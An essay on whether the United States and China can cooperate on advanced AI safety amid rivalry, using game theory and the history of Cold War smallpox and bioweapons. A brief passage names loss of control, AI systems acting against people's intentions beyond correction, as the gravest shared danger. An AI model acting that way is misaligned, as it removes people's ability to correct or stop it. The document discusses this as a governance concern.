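# Shared interests and rivalry between great powers in the governance of advanced AI

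## What do the great powers share, and what do they dispute, over advanced AI?

The United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and each regards the other as its main competitor. Both governments also acknowledge that AI could harm them both. Researchers and officials have therefore asked whether the two could agree on safeguards for the most advanced systems without settling their other disputes.

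Events on 19 November 2026 show the difficulty of cooperating on AI safety amid rivalry over chips. President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen that day and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A US rule that took effect the same day requires data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies to get a licence for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

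A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that competition over AI would not affect Trump and Xi's understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. In the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Whether these two positions are compatible depends on what the United States and China both want and what each wants at the other's expense.

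### The powers and their models

A great power is a state strong enough to shape the international order. In AI, these are chiefly the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls them the two leading global AI powers. A safety agreement that left out either of them would not cover a large part of the most advanced work. Russia matters here mainly because of its nuclear weapons and territorial disputes.

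By public measures, Chinese models are a few months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) examined open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on a combined index of tests, against 368 for the American leader, Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. Other measures give different gaps. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference at around 3 percent in October. But in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reported that an earlier Kimi model scored 32.2 percent on a government test of hacking ability, where top US models averaged 76.2 percent. Laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, which no public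 index captures.

Much of the rivalry concerns what advanced AI may become. Transformative AI is AI that changes economies, science and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because this definition is based on effects, nobody can tell whether a model qualifies just by inspecting it, and two governments can prepare for transformative AI with quite different ideas of how near it is. American official language adds to the confusion. The Trump administration now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, applies the label even to chips and servers already on sale. American statements about SI are therefore often about AI in general.

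### What both sides want

Rivals share an interest when they prefer the same outcome, whether to gain a benefit or avoid a harm. Their reasons can differ, and neither has to wish the other well. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The two governments were still rivals, but neither wanted anyone to set off a Soviet warhead without orders.

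The United States and China both want some benefits from AI that they can share, above all in medicine, economic growth and science. A drug that AI helps to discover in one country can treat patients in the other, and both can use published scientific results. Rivals have pooled money and skill for such ends before, as the United States and Russia did on the International Space Station. Growth is the most awkward of these benefits because, although each country wants to be richer and buys from the other, a richer rival can also afford more weapons.

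The two countries also face joint dangers, which neither can keep out alone. An AI system might malfunction in one country's financial markets and spread losses to the other's. A terrorist group might use a capable model to design a pathogen, which would infect people regardless of where the model was developed. The gravest of these dangers is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. People in both countries would be at risk, whichever one had developed the system.

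A danger that threatens both sides can still divide them. AI-assisted hacking can hit Chinese hospitals as well as American ones, so it seems a natural subject for joint work. But Bessent described it as something people do with Chinese models, and concluded that America must stay ahead. Open-weight release makes the threat more pressing, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it. An official can use that fact to argue for common safeguards or for a wider lead, depending on whether they think first of the attacker or of where the attacker's tools came from.

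The last group is joint rules, which both sides want because they make an accidental war less likely. Suppose one side's automated warning system mistakes a naval exercise for an attack and triggers a response, the other side's system answers it, and a war follows that neither government wanted. A rule can lower this risk without requiring either side to give up its weapons or ambitions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory to see what the others were doing. The United States and Russia have both since left it. They also cite a November 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese leaders that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said he wanted the new AI talks to guard against shared risks and prevent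 a misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What each wants at the other's expense

In the same speech, Bessent warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". The oldest of these conflicts are over territory. Beijing claims Taiwan, a self-governing island that the United States arms. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Russia's war in Ukraine is also over territory. AI did not cause these disputes, and no agreement about AI would end them, but AI affects who would win a war over them, so each military has a reason to want better AI than its opponent.

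The second conflict is over the technological lead. Both countries can build more capable systems every year, but one can gain the lead only if the other loses it. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that when Xi visited the White House in September 2026, Trump was arguing for unfettered AI development to keep America's edge, while China complained that US export controls held its companies back. Washington values the controls because they constrain Chinese firms, so no wording of an agreement would give both governments what they want from them.

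Finally, the two countries disagree about who should write the rules for AI and what kind of government it should serve. China is a one-party state and the United States an electoral democracy, and each has reason to fear the other's institutions setting the rules. Xi called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he granted that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

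Each president's stated view is roughly what one would expect from his country's position in the AI race, whatever he privately believes about the danger. A country that is behind gives up less when everyone accepts a limit, and it gains a say in standards that the leading country might otherwise set alone. The leading country has the opposite incentives. The presidents' statements therefore don't by themselves show that Beijing cares about safety and Washington does not.

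These headings overlap in practice, which causes much of the trouble. The same data centre full of advanced chips can search for new medicines and train a military system. When a Chinese hospital gains from better computing, that can be described as a joint benefit or as a loss of American lead.

### Why a shared interest may not be enough

Two simple models from game theory help show why governments that want the same outcome can still fail to reach it. In both, each government must decide whether to release its most powerful AI system at once or hold it back until safety tests are complete.

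In the first game, releasing early is the better choice whatever the rival does. A government that releases early wins the lead if its rival waits, and avoids falling behind if its rival releases too. Both therefore release untested systems, though each would have preferred that both wait. Theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Sincere concern about safety is not enough to change this outcome. Something has to make early release less attractive, such as a penalty or the expectation that the rival will retaliate later.

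The second game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each side wants to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to do so. A government in this position thinks an untested system could ruin its owner along with everyone else, so it would rather wait than release early if its rival also waits. It would release early only if it feared that the rival would release first. To cooperate, each government needs good reason to believe that the other will wait, but neither needs the threat of a penalty.

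The game the United States and China are playing depends a good deal on what their leaders believe the winner would gain. It looks like a prisoner's dilemma if they think the first country to build transformative AI will enjoy a secure advantage, and more like a stag hunt if they think a careless winner would lose control of its AI. The leaders can disagree about this, so one government can face a prisoner's dilemma while the other faces a stag hunt. Speeches are poor evidence of which game a government thinks it is playing, because in both games it wants the other side to show restraint and so has reason to praise it.

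Concern about relative gains, meaning what a state gets from a deal compared with its rival, can also block a deal that both sides would keep. Suppose a joint research programme would make the American economy 2 percent larger and the Chinese economy 4 percent larger. Washington should sign if it considers only its absolute gains, which are what it gets regardless of what China gets. But an official who worries that China will spend the extra wealth on ships and missiles may refuse, and the refusal is not irrational if a conflict over Taiwan seems likely. This worry is weaker for a cancer treatment than for general-purpose AI research, whose results are easily applied to weapons. Bucknall and colleagues give it as a reason why a leading state may decline even joint safety work, which could help its rival catch up.

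How much a government must risk also depends on the kind of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and "collaboration" for parties that pursue those goals jointly, though they acknowledge that scholars do not all use the words this way. If Washington and Beijing each promise to keep humans in charge of their own nuclear weapons, they coordinate, and their engineers do not have to meet. If they test a model together, they collaborate, and each learns something about how the other works. Governments find collaboration easier with friends. For example, British and American state institutes jointly ran the hacking test on which Kimi did badly, published as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

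Scientists have cooperated much more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other pair of countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. Most American safety papers still have no foreign author. Rivalry therefore does not rule out joint work, but researchers can write papers together without committing their countries' armies or industries to anything.

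Shared interests alone are not enough for governments to reach an agreement. Each side also needs some trust that the other will keep its word when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. One modest way to build that trust is to start with easier issues. George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Ng (2026) for *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, suggested beginning with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, before contentious matters like AI and chips. Where there is little trust, an agreement needs verification, meaning checks that a party has done what it says or promised. Both sides must also find the agreement's division of gains and burdens acceptable.

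Disagreement over who gains more could by itself prevent a deal that both governments want. If Washington and Beijing, both afraid of losing control of AI systems, decided to cap their capability, and each trusted the other and could check, they would still have to choose the level. A cap at the current American frontier would let Chinese developers erase the American lead, perhaps within months on Raschka's figures. A cap that stopped each country where it stands would keep China in second place for as long as the agreement lasted. Either cap might reduce the danger they both fear, but each government would have a strong reason to reject the version the other preferred.

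## When does a common interest lead rivals to cooperate?

No court or world government can make the United States or China keep a promise to the other. International relations theorists call this condition anarchy and have long asked why states under it keep some agreements and break or refuse others. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, looked for the answer in three factors: what each side stands to gain or lose, whether the sides expect to deal with each other again, and how many sides there are.

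Oye also advised checking that a mutual interest exists. It does only if both sides prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, which means breaking the deal or staying out of it. If even one side prefers joint defection, a situation Oye calls Deadlock, trust and inspection will not produce an agreement. Trump's opposition to global AI rules could be an example, if he would rather race than accept a limit that China also kept. If he would accept such a limit but doubts that China would keep it, repeated dealings might help.

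### Dealing with the same rival again

When two players meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better to defect. Repetition can change this, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the dilemma against one another repeatedly. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod and Robert Keohane soon applied this reasoning to states, which also face the same rivals year after year.

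In a simple numerical example, both sides earn 3 in each round if both cooperate (the reward) and 1 if both defect (the punishment). If only one defects, it earns 5 (the temptation) and the other earns 0 (the sucker's payoff). Let w be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. At w = 0.9, a gain next round is worth 90% of the same gain now, and a gain the round after that is worth 81%. A government has a lower w if it is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

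Now suppose each side cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. A government that keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − w) in total. One that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation pays at least as well when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which simplifies to w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Neither side has to like or trust the other's intentions. Each only has to care enough about later rounds, and to expect that the other will punish a betrayal.

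The result depends on how the sides punish defection. Tit for tat is more forgiving than permanent retaliation, so a rival could exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation, earning 5, then 0, then 5. W has to be at least two-thirds to make that unprofitable.

Cooperation also depends on what each side can see. Oye stresses that a state must be able to distinguish cooperation from defection before it can respond in kind. If a state can hide its cheating for n rounds, it collects 5 per round, and the condition for cooperation becomes wⁿ ≥ 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, cooperation survives six rounds of hidden cheating but fails at seven. This is a serious problem for AI because a laboratory can keep a stronger model unreleased for months without any outward sign, whereas satellites can photograph a missile silo.

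In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) recommended two remedies that fit this analysis. The first is inspection, which gives warning but cannot guarantee that a peaceful rival will stay peaceful. The second, which he took from the strategist Thomas Schelling, is to break one large transaction into many small ones, so that neither side gains or loses much from a single betrayal. For example, two governments could agree to test one generation of models before release and then decide whether to do the same for the next. They would risk much less than by promising ten years of restraint at once.

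However, Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the prospect of a long future makes a deal easier to enforce but can make its terms harder to settle, because each side has more reason to hold out for a better share. Suppose a government can accept a deal worth 3 a round now, or refuse for one round, earn 1, and then get a deal worth 3.5 a round. At w = 0.9, holding out is worth 32.5 and accepting is worth 30. At w = 0.5, holding out is worth 4.5 and accepting is worth 6. Rival governments could therefore find it hardest to agree on where to set a cap on AI capability if both expected the cap to last for decades.

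### When one round could settle the contest

Repeated dealings support cooperation only while neither side knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, since neither could punish the other afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A government that expects transformative AI to decide the rivalry may think it knows roughly when the last round will come.

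Even without a fixed date, a decisive lead in AI could leave the victim of a betrayal unable to retaliate. This is a form of commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself now to keep a promise that it may later be strong enough to break. Both governments might sincerely want a joint limit, but each might see that the other would have no reason to respect it after pulling far enough ahead.

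Suppose that w is 0.9 and that, after a betrayal, the loser has a 40 percent chance of still being able to retaliate. If it can, the betrayer earns 1 a round from then on. If it cannot, the betrayer goes on earning 5. Cooperation holds only if w multiplied by the chance of retaliation is at least 0.5, which here requires a chance of about 56 percent. At 40 percent, the product is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so cooperation fails, since betrayal is worth 35.6 and continued cooperation 30. At 80 percent, the product is 0.72, betrayal is worth 21.2, and cooperation holds.

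Nobody can measure this chance for a system that does not exist yet. Today's gap of a few months suggests that it is high, since a country that lost a round could expect to recover. But AI that speeds up AI research might widen its owner's lead faster than the rival could close it.

Nuclear weapons are better at deterring attacks than at enforcing AI agreements. As Jervis explains, a state whose missile submarines survive an attack can still destroy the attacker's cities, so even a technically superior rival has reason not to attack it. An AI system that could locate those submarines would be alarming for this reason. But a government could hardly make a believable threat of nuclear war over a skipped safety test. To enforce an AI agreement, governments would need smaller penalties, such as cutting off trade or resuming their own development, and a state with a large enough AI lead might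 be indifferent to those.

The sucker's payoff of 0 does not affect any of these results, because they assume that each side is sure the other will begin by cooperating. The payoff matters when a government is unsure whether its rival will cooperate at all, and Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drove states apart more strongly than anything else. If w is still 0.9 and both sides can always retaliate, a government with a sucker's payoff of 0 should cooperate if it sees more than about a 6 percent chance that its rival will too. If the sucker's payoff is −50, it needs a chance of more than about 76 percent.

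When American officials debated the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how dangerous it would be for the Soviets to get it first. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters predicted, in a line Jervis quotes, that if the Soviets got the bomb first "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who disagree about an AI race often disagree about the same question of how dangerous it would be to come second.

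Jervis also found a 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. An argument for racing has the same gap if it covers only an American and a Chinese victory in AI.

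### When the rival gains more

In the discussion so far, each government has considered only its own payoff. Jervis even suggested that a state can help itself by raising what its rival gains from cooperation, because a rival with more to lose is more likely to keep the deal. In a footnote, he added that the extra benefits must not make the rival more able to threaten the state later.

Joseph Grieco built much of his case against the optimists on that kind of worry. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that they had misunderstood how anarchy discourages states from cooperating. In passages quoted by Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, he maintained that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that brings it large absolute gains if it believes its partners are gaining more. He proposed this formula for how much a state values a deal:

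U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. When k is 0, the state cares only about absolute gains.

Suppose a government values a deal at its own gain minus k times the amount by which its rival gains more, and that k = 1. A joint medical project that yields 4 to the government and 6 to its rival is worth 4 − (6 − 4) = 2, so the government accepts. A transfer of chip technology that yields 2 to the government and 6 to its rival is worth 2 − (6 − 2) = −2, so it refuses, even though it would gain in absolute terms. Any k between 0.5 and 2 leads to the same two decisions. A government can therefore cooperate on disease and refuse to share chip technology without changing its attitude to its rival.

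Concern for relative gains also makes cooperation harder to sustain in the repeated game. With k = 1, a government that betrays its rival earns 5 and also values its lead of 5, so its temptation payoff rises to 10. The weight needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78, so the effective weight of 0.72, which was high enough before, is now too low.

Lieshout found two faults in Grieco's account. First, the formula makes states less concerned about relative gains than Grieco's text suggests. If a deal gives a state 25 and its partner 60, and k is 0.7, the state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 and accepts, although its partner gains far more. Second, Grieco left out what happens if there is no deal. This omission matters a good deal for technology. If China would gain 5 by developing the chips itself, refusing the transfer would leave an American government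 with 0 − (5 − 0) = −5, worse than the −2 it gets from the transfer. The case for refusing therefore depends on how much refusal would slow China down.

Grieco also held that k is above zero even between allies, but Jervis's history suggests otherwise. After Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed, because they faced a common enemy. Washington and Beijing are far from wanting each other to be strong, so a positive k is a reasonable assumption for them.

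For some goods, the size of k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, hardly matters. A positional good, such as primacy, is one that a side can gain only if another loses it. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of the disputed border between India and China, where any land one country gains is lost to the other, even if accepting a division creates goodwill. The essay concludes that the usual contrast between absolute and relative gains obscures more than it reveals. An AI lead is also positional. If one state gives up 3 so that its rival can gain 3, Grieco's formula gives the first state −3 − 6k, which is negative even if that state doesn't care about relative gains.

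### Force and the number of rivals

Grieco treated sensitivity to relative gains as a lasting feature of states under anarchy, but Robert Powell thought it depended on their circumstances. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Powell used a simple model in which states care about relative gains only when a rival could turn its extra gains into force against them. Cooperation collapses when the losses from fighting are small enough to make war a real option, but the same states can accept unequal gains when those losses are too large.

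Grieco's k can express this idea. Suppose losing a war would lower a government's payoff by 100, and each unit of the gap raises its chance of losing by 2 percentage points. If it puts the chance of war at 50 percent, each unit of the gap lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1, so k is 1 and it refuses the chip transfer. If it puts the chance of war at 5 percent, k is 0.1, the same transfer is worth 1.6, and it accepts.

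Powell's argument also implies that k should be lower for a cancer drug than for advanced chips, which have more military uses. This distinction is harder to apply with AI, because a project to find drugs may involve sharing a general model that could also help design weapons. If that raised k to 3, the medical project in the earlier example would be worth 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, and the government would refuse it too. Its decision could therefore depend on whether the partners share the model or only the medicines it helps them find.

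Duncan Snidal's reply concerned the number of states involved. He accepted that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. It can even turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two sides are each deciding whether to wait before releasing a powerful AI system. Each earns 4 if both wait and 2 if neither does. If only one releases, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Neither wants to release first. But with k = 1, each side values its lead over the other as much as its own payoff, so releasing alone is worth 3 + 3 = 6, which is more than the 4 from waiting together. Any k above one-third makes releasing alone the better choice, so two governments that both fear careless release could still race.

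Snidal argued that this concern weakens when there are more than two states. Suppose the chip transfer still gives a state 2 and its rival 6, but there is also a second rival of equal importance that gains nothing. The state's rivals now gain 3 on average, so the deal is worth 2 − (3 − 2) = 1 to the state, and it accepts. It falls behind the first rival but moves ahead of the second. If a state turned down every such deal, the others might make them without it.

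This reply is only partly reassuring for advanced AI, where two countries are well ahead of the rest. If the third rival counts for only a tenth of the comparison, the average gain is 5.4, the deal is worth −1.4, and the state refuses. Oye also found that cooperation gets harder as the number of players rises. A third leading AI power might make the United States less worried about China's share of a deal, but the United States would then have another government to monitor and, if necessary, punish.

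The theorists did not settle the matter. In a joint exchange by Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, later argued that the standard analysis relied on two inaccurate assumptions. This debate was mainly about a world of many comparable states, whereas the contest over advanced AI is closer to the two-state case, in which Snidal himself expected concern about relative gains to hinder cooperation.

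### Arms for defence and arms for attack

Whether a rival's gain is threatening depends partly on what the rival can do with it. Jervis's name for the underlying difficulty is the security dilemma: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies whether or not any British minister intended to. Jervis argued that the dilemma is sometimes severe and sometimes mild, depending on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell arms for one from arms for the other. Together these give four cases:

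| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms for attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm like aggressors | Rivals still alarm each other, but both can be fairly secure |
| **Arms for attack and defence differ** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay | Doubly stable |

Nuclear missiles are his best example of the difference. A land-based missile can destroy cities in retaliation or the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so each side's missiles threaten the other's. Submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were not the main means of attacking other submarines. If both sides relied on them, one side could build more without giving the other a reason to respond.

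Diplomats between the world wars tried to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons among ordinary arms, with little success. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons clearly belonged in one category even if nobody could draw an exact line between the two. Most delegations did agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

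Advanced AI does badly on this test. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help an intruder break into it, so an inspector who examined the model would learn little about its owner's intentions. Rivals can also infer almost nothing about military plans from the construction of AI data centres, because these have obvious commercial value. Jervis observed that a new railway alarms a neighbour more if it has no commercial value, because then only a military purpose can explain it. General AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table.

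It is much less clear whether AI that finds software flaws favours attack or defence. Software owners can search their own code before an attacker does, but an attacker may need only one flaw that they missed. Jervis was cautious even about weapons that armies had already used. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, some analysts concluded that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but he found that the evidence did not support a firm judgement.

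Governments act on their beliefs about the balance, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected attack to succeed again. They planned to strike early, but trenches and machine guns stopped their armies. A false belief that the first country with transformative AI will win everything could do similar damage. Governments would think a loser less likely to be able to retaliate, and by the earlier arithmetic, that belief is enough to end cooperation even if the real chance of retaliation is high.

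Some products of AI are easier to classify as offensive or defensive than the models behind them. A finished vaccine protects people and is not itself a weapon, so it seems defensive, like Jervis's fortresses. But Jervis noted that aggressors want fortifications too, and a state that had vaccinated only its own population could release a pathogen at less risk to itself. Sharing the vaccine with the rival would remove that advantage and make both populations safer.

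## Have rivals managed to fight disease together, and can they do it with AI?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union shared vaccine on a very large scale in the campaign that ended smallpox. The virus killed about a third of the people who caught its most common form. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010) cites an estimate of 300 million deaths in the twentieth century, more than twice as many as all that century's wars caused. Nobody has caught smallpox naturally since 1977. Yet Soviet scientists were developing the virus as a weapon while Soviet factories made most of the vaccine. Anyone who offers the campaign as a model for AI has to account for the weapons work as well as the cooperation.

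### From a Soviet proposal to the last case

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, went to Minneapolis for the World Health Assembly, where members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decide its policy. The Soviet Union had not sent a delegation to an assembly since the WHO was founded ten years earlier. Zhdanov asked the members to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travellers from places such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year, so it had to keep vaccinating. Other countries free of smallpox were also paying to vaccinate their people. Zhdanov reasoned that one coordinated campaign would cost less than vaccinating forever, and he promised 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that could withstand hot climates.

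American officials were unenthusiastic about eradicating smallpox, which they regarded as a Soviet project. The United States was paying for much of a WHO campaign against malaria, in which the Soviets had no part. The World Health Assembly adopted the goal of smallpox eradication in 1959 but voted no special funds for it. For several years the programme had $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field.

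Eradication would have saved both countries money in 1958, just as it did later, but the United States joined the effort only when its other interests changed. The malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, and the Vietnam War was hurting America's reputation in poorer countries. Smallpox also looked easier to beat than malaria, because it had no animal host and its carriers showed symptoms. In May 1965 President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was ready to help end the disease by 1975. Johnson told audiences abroad that such work could help countries move beyond the Cold War, while one official defended American health programmes at home by arguing that disease and poverty bred communism.

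A year after Johnson's pledge, the WHO's director general asked for $2.4 million for smallpox, but French and American delegates tried to cap the budget. Developing countries outvoted them by the narrowest margin of any budget vote in the organisation's history. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, object to histories that begin with American help. They argue that national and regional vaccination drives had already reduced smallpox between 1958 and 1967, and that this progress persuaded governments to expand the programme.

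The expanded campaign began in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. Its staff soon stopped trying to vaccinate everyone and instead looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people living around each one. More than 150,000 health workers took part, most of them from the affected countries. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. After a two-year search for further cases, an international commission confirmed in December 1979 that smallpox had been eradicated, and the World Health Assembly celebrated in May 1980.

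According to Manela, the campaign cost $98 million. The WHO and other international bodies paid about a third, and the United States, their leading donor, gave another $25 million directly. The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses, and the United States about 192 million. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by a Washington think tank, reports that the United States spent $32 million on global eradication and had been spending $15–20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home. The savings therefore covered the cost in about two years.

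### Why the partnership held

Donald Henderson, the American who ran the smallpox campaign from Geneva, depended on Soviet vaccine. Soviet officials had protested that a Russian should have had his job, since the plan was theirs. When Henderson nervously asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, to keep the donations coming, Venediktov replied that the Soviets had checked him out and would support him. Venediktov could guarantee vaccine for only a year at a time, but he explained that Soviet factories usually met a production quota once they had one. Some Soviet batches later proved ineffective, and Henderson handled this privately to avoid embarrassing anyone.

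The theory of repeated dealings helps explain why this worked. Each annual donation was the kind of small transaction Schelling recommended. The WHO could see whether a shipment arrived, and laboratories could test its quality. A government that stopped contributing could not have hidden it for long, and would have gained little by stopping.

Manela gives more weight to people and institutions. Leaders in Moscow and Washington took little interest in the programme once they had approved it, which left doctors and middle-ranking officials free to carry it out. The programme was also hard to use to put pressure on other governments, unlike food aid, which Johnson had tried to use that way with India. The WHO mattered because each superpower could let it take credit that neither would have given the other.

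Henderson remembered only one political quarrel, when a Soviet co-author refused to let the final report quote the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela suspects that relations were more strained than Henderson remembered, and archival records support him, but the quarrels did not stop the vaccine effort.

An earlier project had required more trust. In the 1950s the American virologist Albert Sabin developed an oral polio vaccine from live, weakened virus. Many American children had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine, so Sabin needed a large unprotected population elsewhere to test his own. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) describes how the two countries' foreign ministries put him in touch with the Soviet virologists Mikhail Chumakov and Anatoli Smorodintsev in 1956. They visited Sabin's laboratory in Cincinnati, watched by a suspected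 KGB man, and Sabin went to Moscow the same year. Within two years a shipment of the virus strains reached the Soviet Union on dry ice.

The Soviet health minister obstructed the trials, so Chumakov appealed directly to the Kremlin. According to Hotez's earlier *Vaccine Diplomacy* (2014), Soviet doctors gave the vaccine to 10 million children and eventually to 100 million people under 20. A WHO representative confirmed that it was safe and prevented polio.

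The two sides took very different risks. Soviet families bore the medical danger, while Sabin gave up control of the strains, which Chumakov's laboratory could grow in any quantity. Sabin could accept this risk because a weakened polio virus made a good vaccine but a poor weapon. A general AI model is just as hard to recall once someone has a copy, and it could be useful as a weapon.

### The same virus as a weapon

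The Soviet biological weapons programme began in the late 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls smallpox perhaps the most powerful weapon the programme produced in the decades after the Second World War. The Soviet health ministry, which had proposed eradicating smallpox, ran some of the related research.

The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969. Three years later, it and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons but has no system of inspection. The Soviet Union was then beginning a huge expansion of its programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The convention came into force in 1975, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, which discusses Milton Leitenberg,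 Raymond Zilinskas and Jens Kuhn's history of the programme, thought this was possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War.

The amount of smallpox the programme made is less certain. Ken Alibek, one of its former managers, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) of dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. But Zilinskas points out that the civilian staff lacked clearance for the highest-level decisions, and Carus notes that almost nothing is known about how the military meant to use its biological weapons.

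In 1971 the Soviet government kept a smallpox outbreak from the eradication campaign, which depended on finding every case. The disease infected ten people in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and killed three. Few people outside the Soviet Union knew about the outbreak until Tucker and Zilinskas (2002) published a translation of the official report in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*. The first patient had sailed on a research ship that passed near Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the military tested biological weapons in the open air. Alan Zelicoff, who analysed the outbreak for the same publication, believed that a test had infected her. Other experts found the dates consistent with this but could not exclude an infection on shore.

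Zilinskas describes two Soviet motives that could recur with AI. The first was money for science. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West's and saw that the military could pay for it to catch up. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he complained that the Party wouldn't fund anyone who offered ten new drugs: "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The second was distrust. The KGB told scientists in secret laboratories that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

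The United States had kept its promise but could not prove it. It is hard to say whether inspections would have changed Soviet policy. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but did not necessarily tell their subordinates. Inspections would at least have made the truth harder to withhold, and would have put the Soviet programme at risk of discovery.

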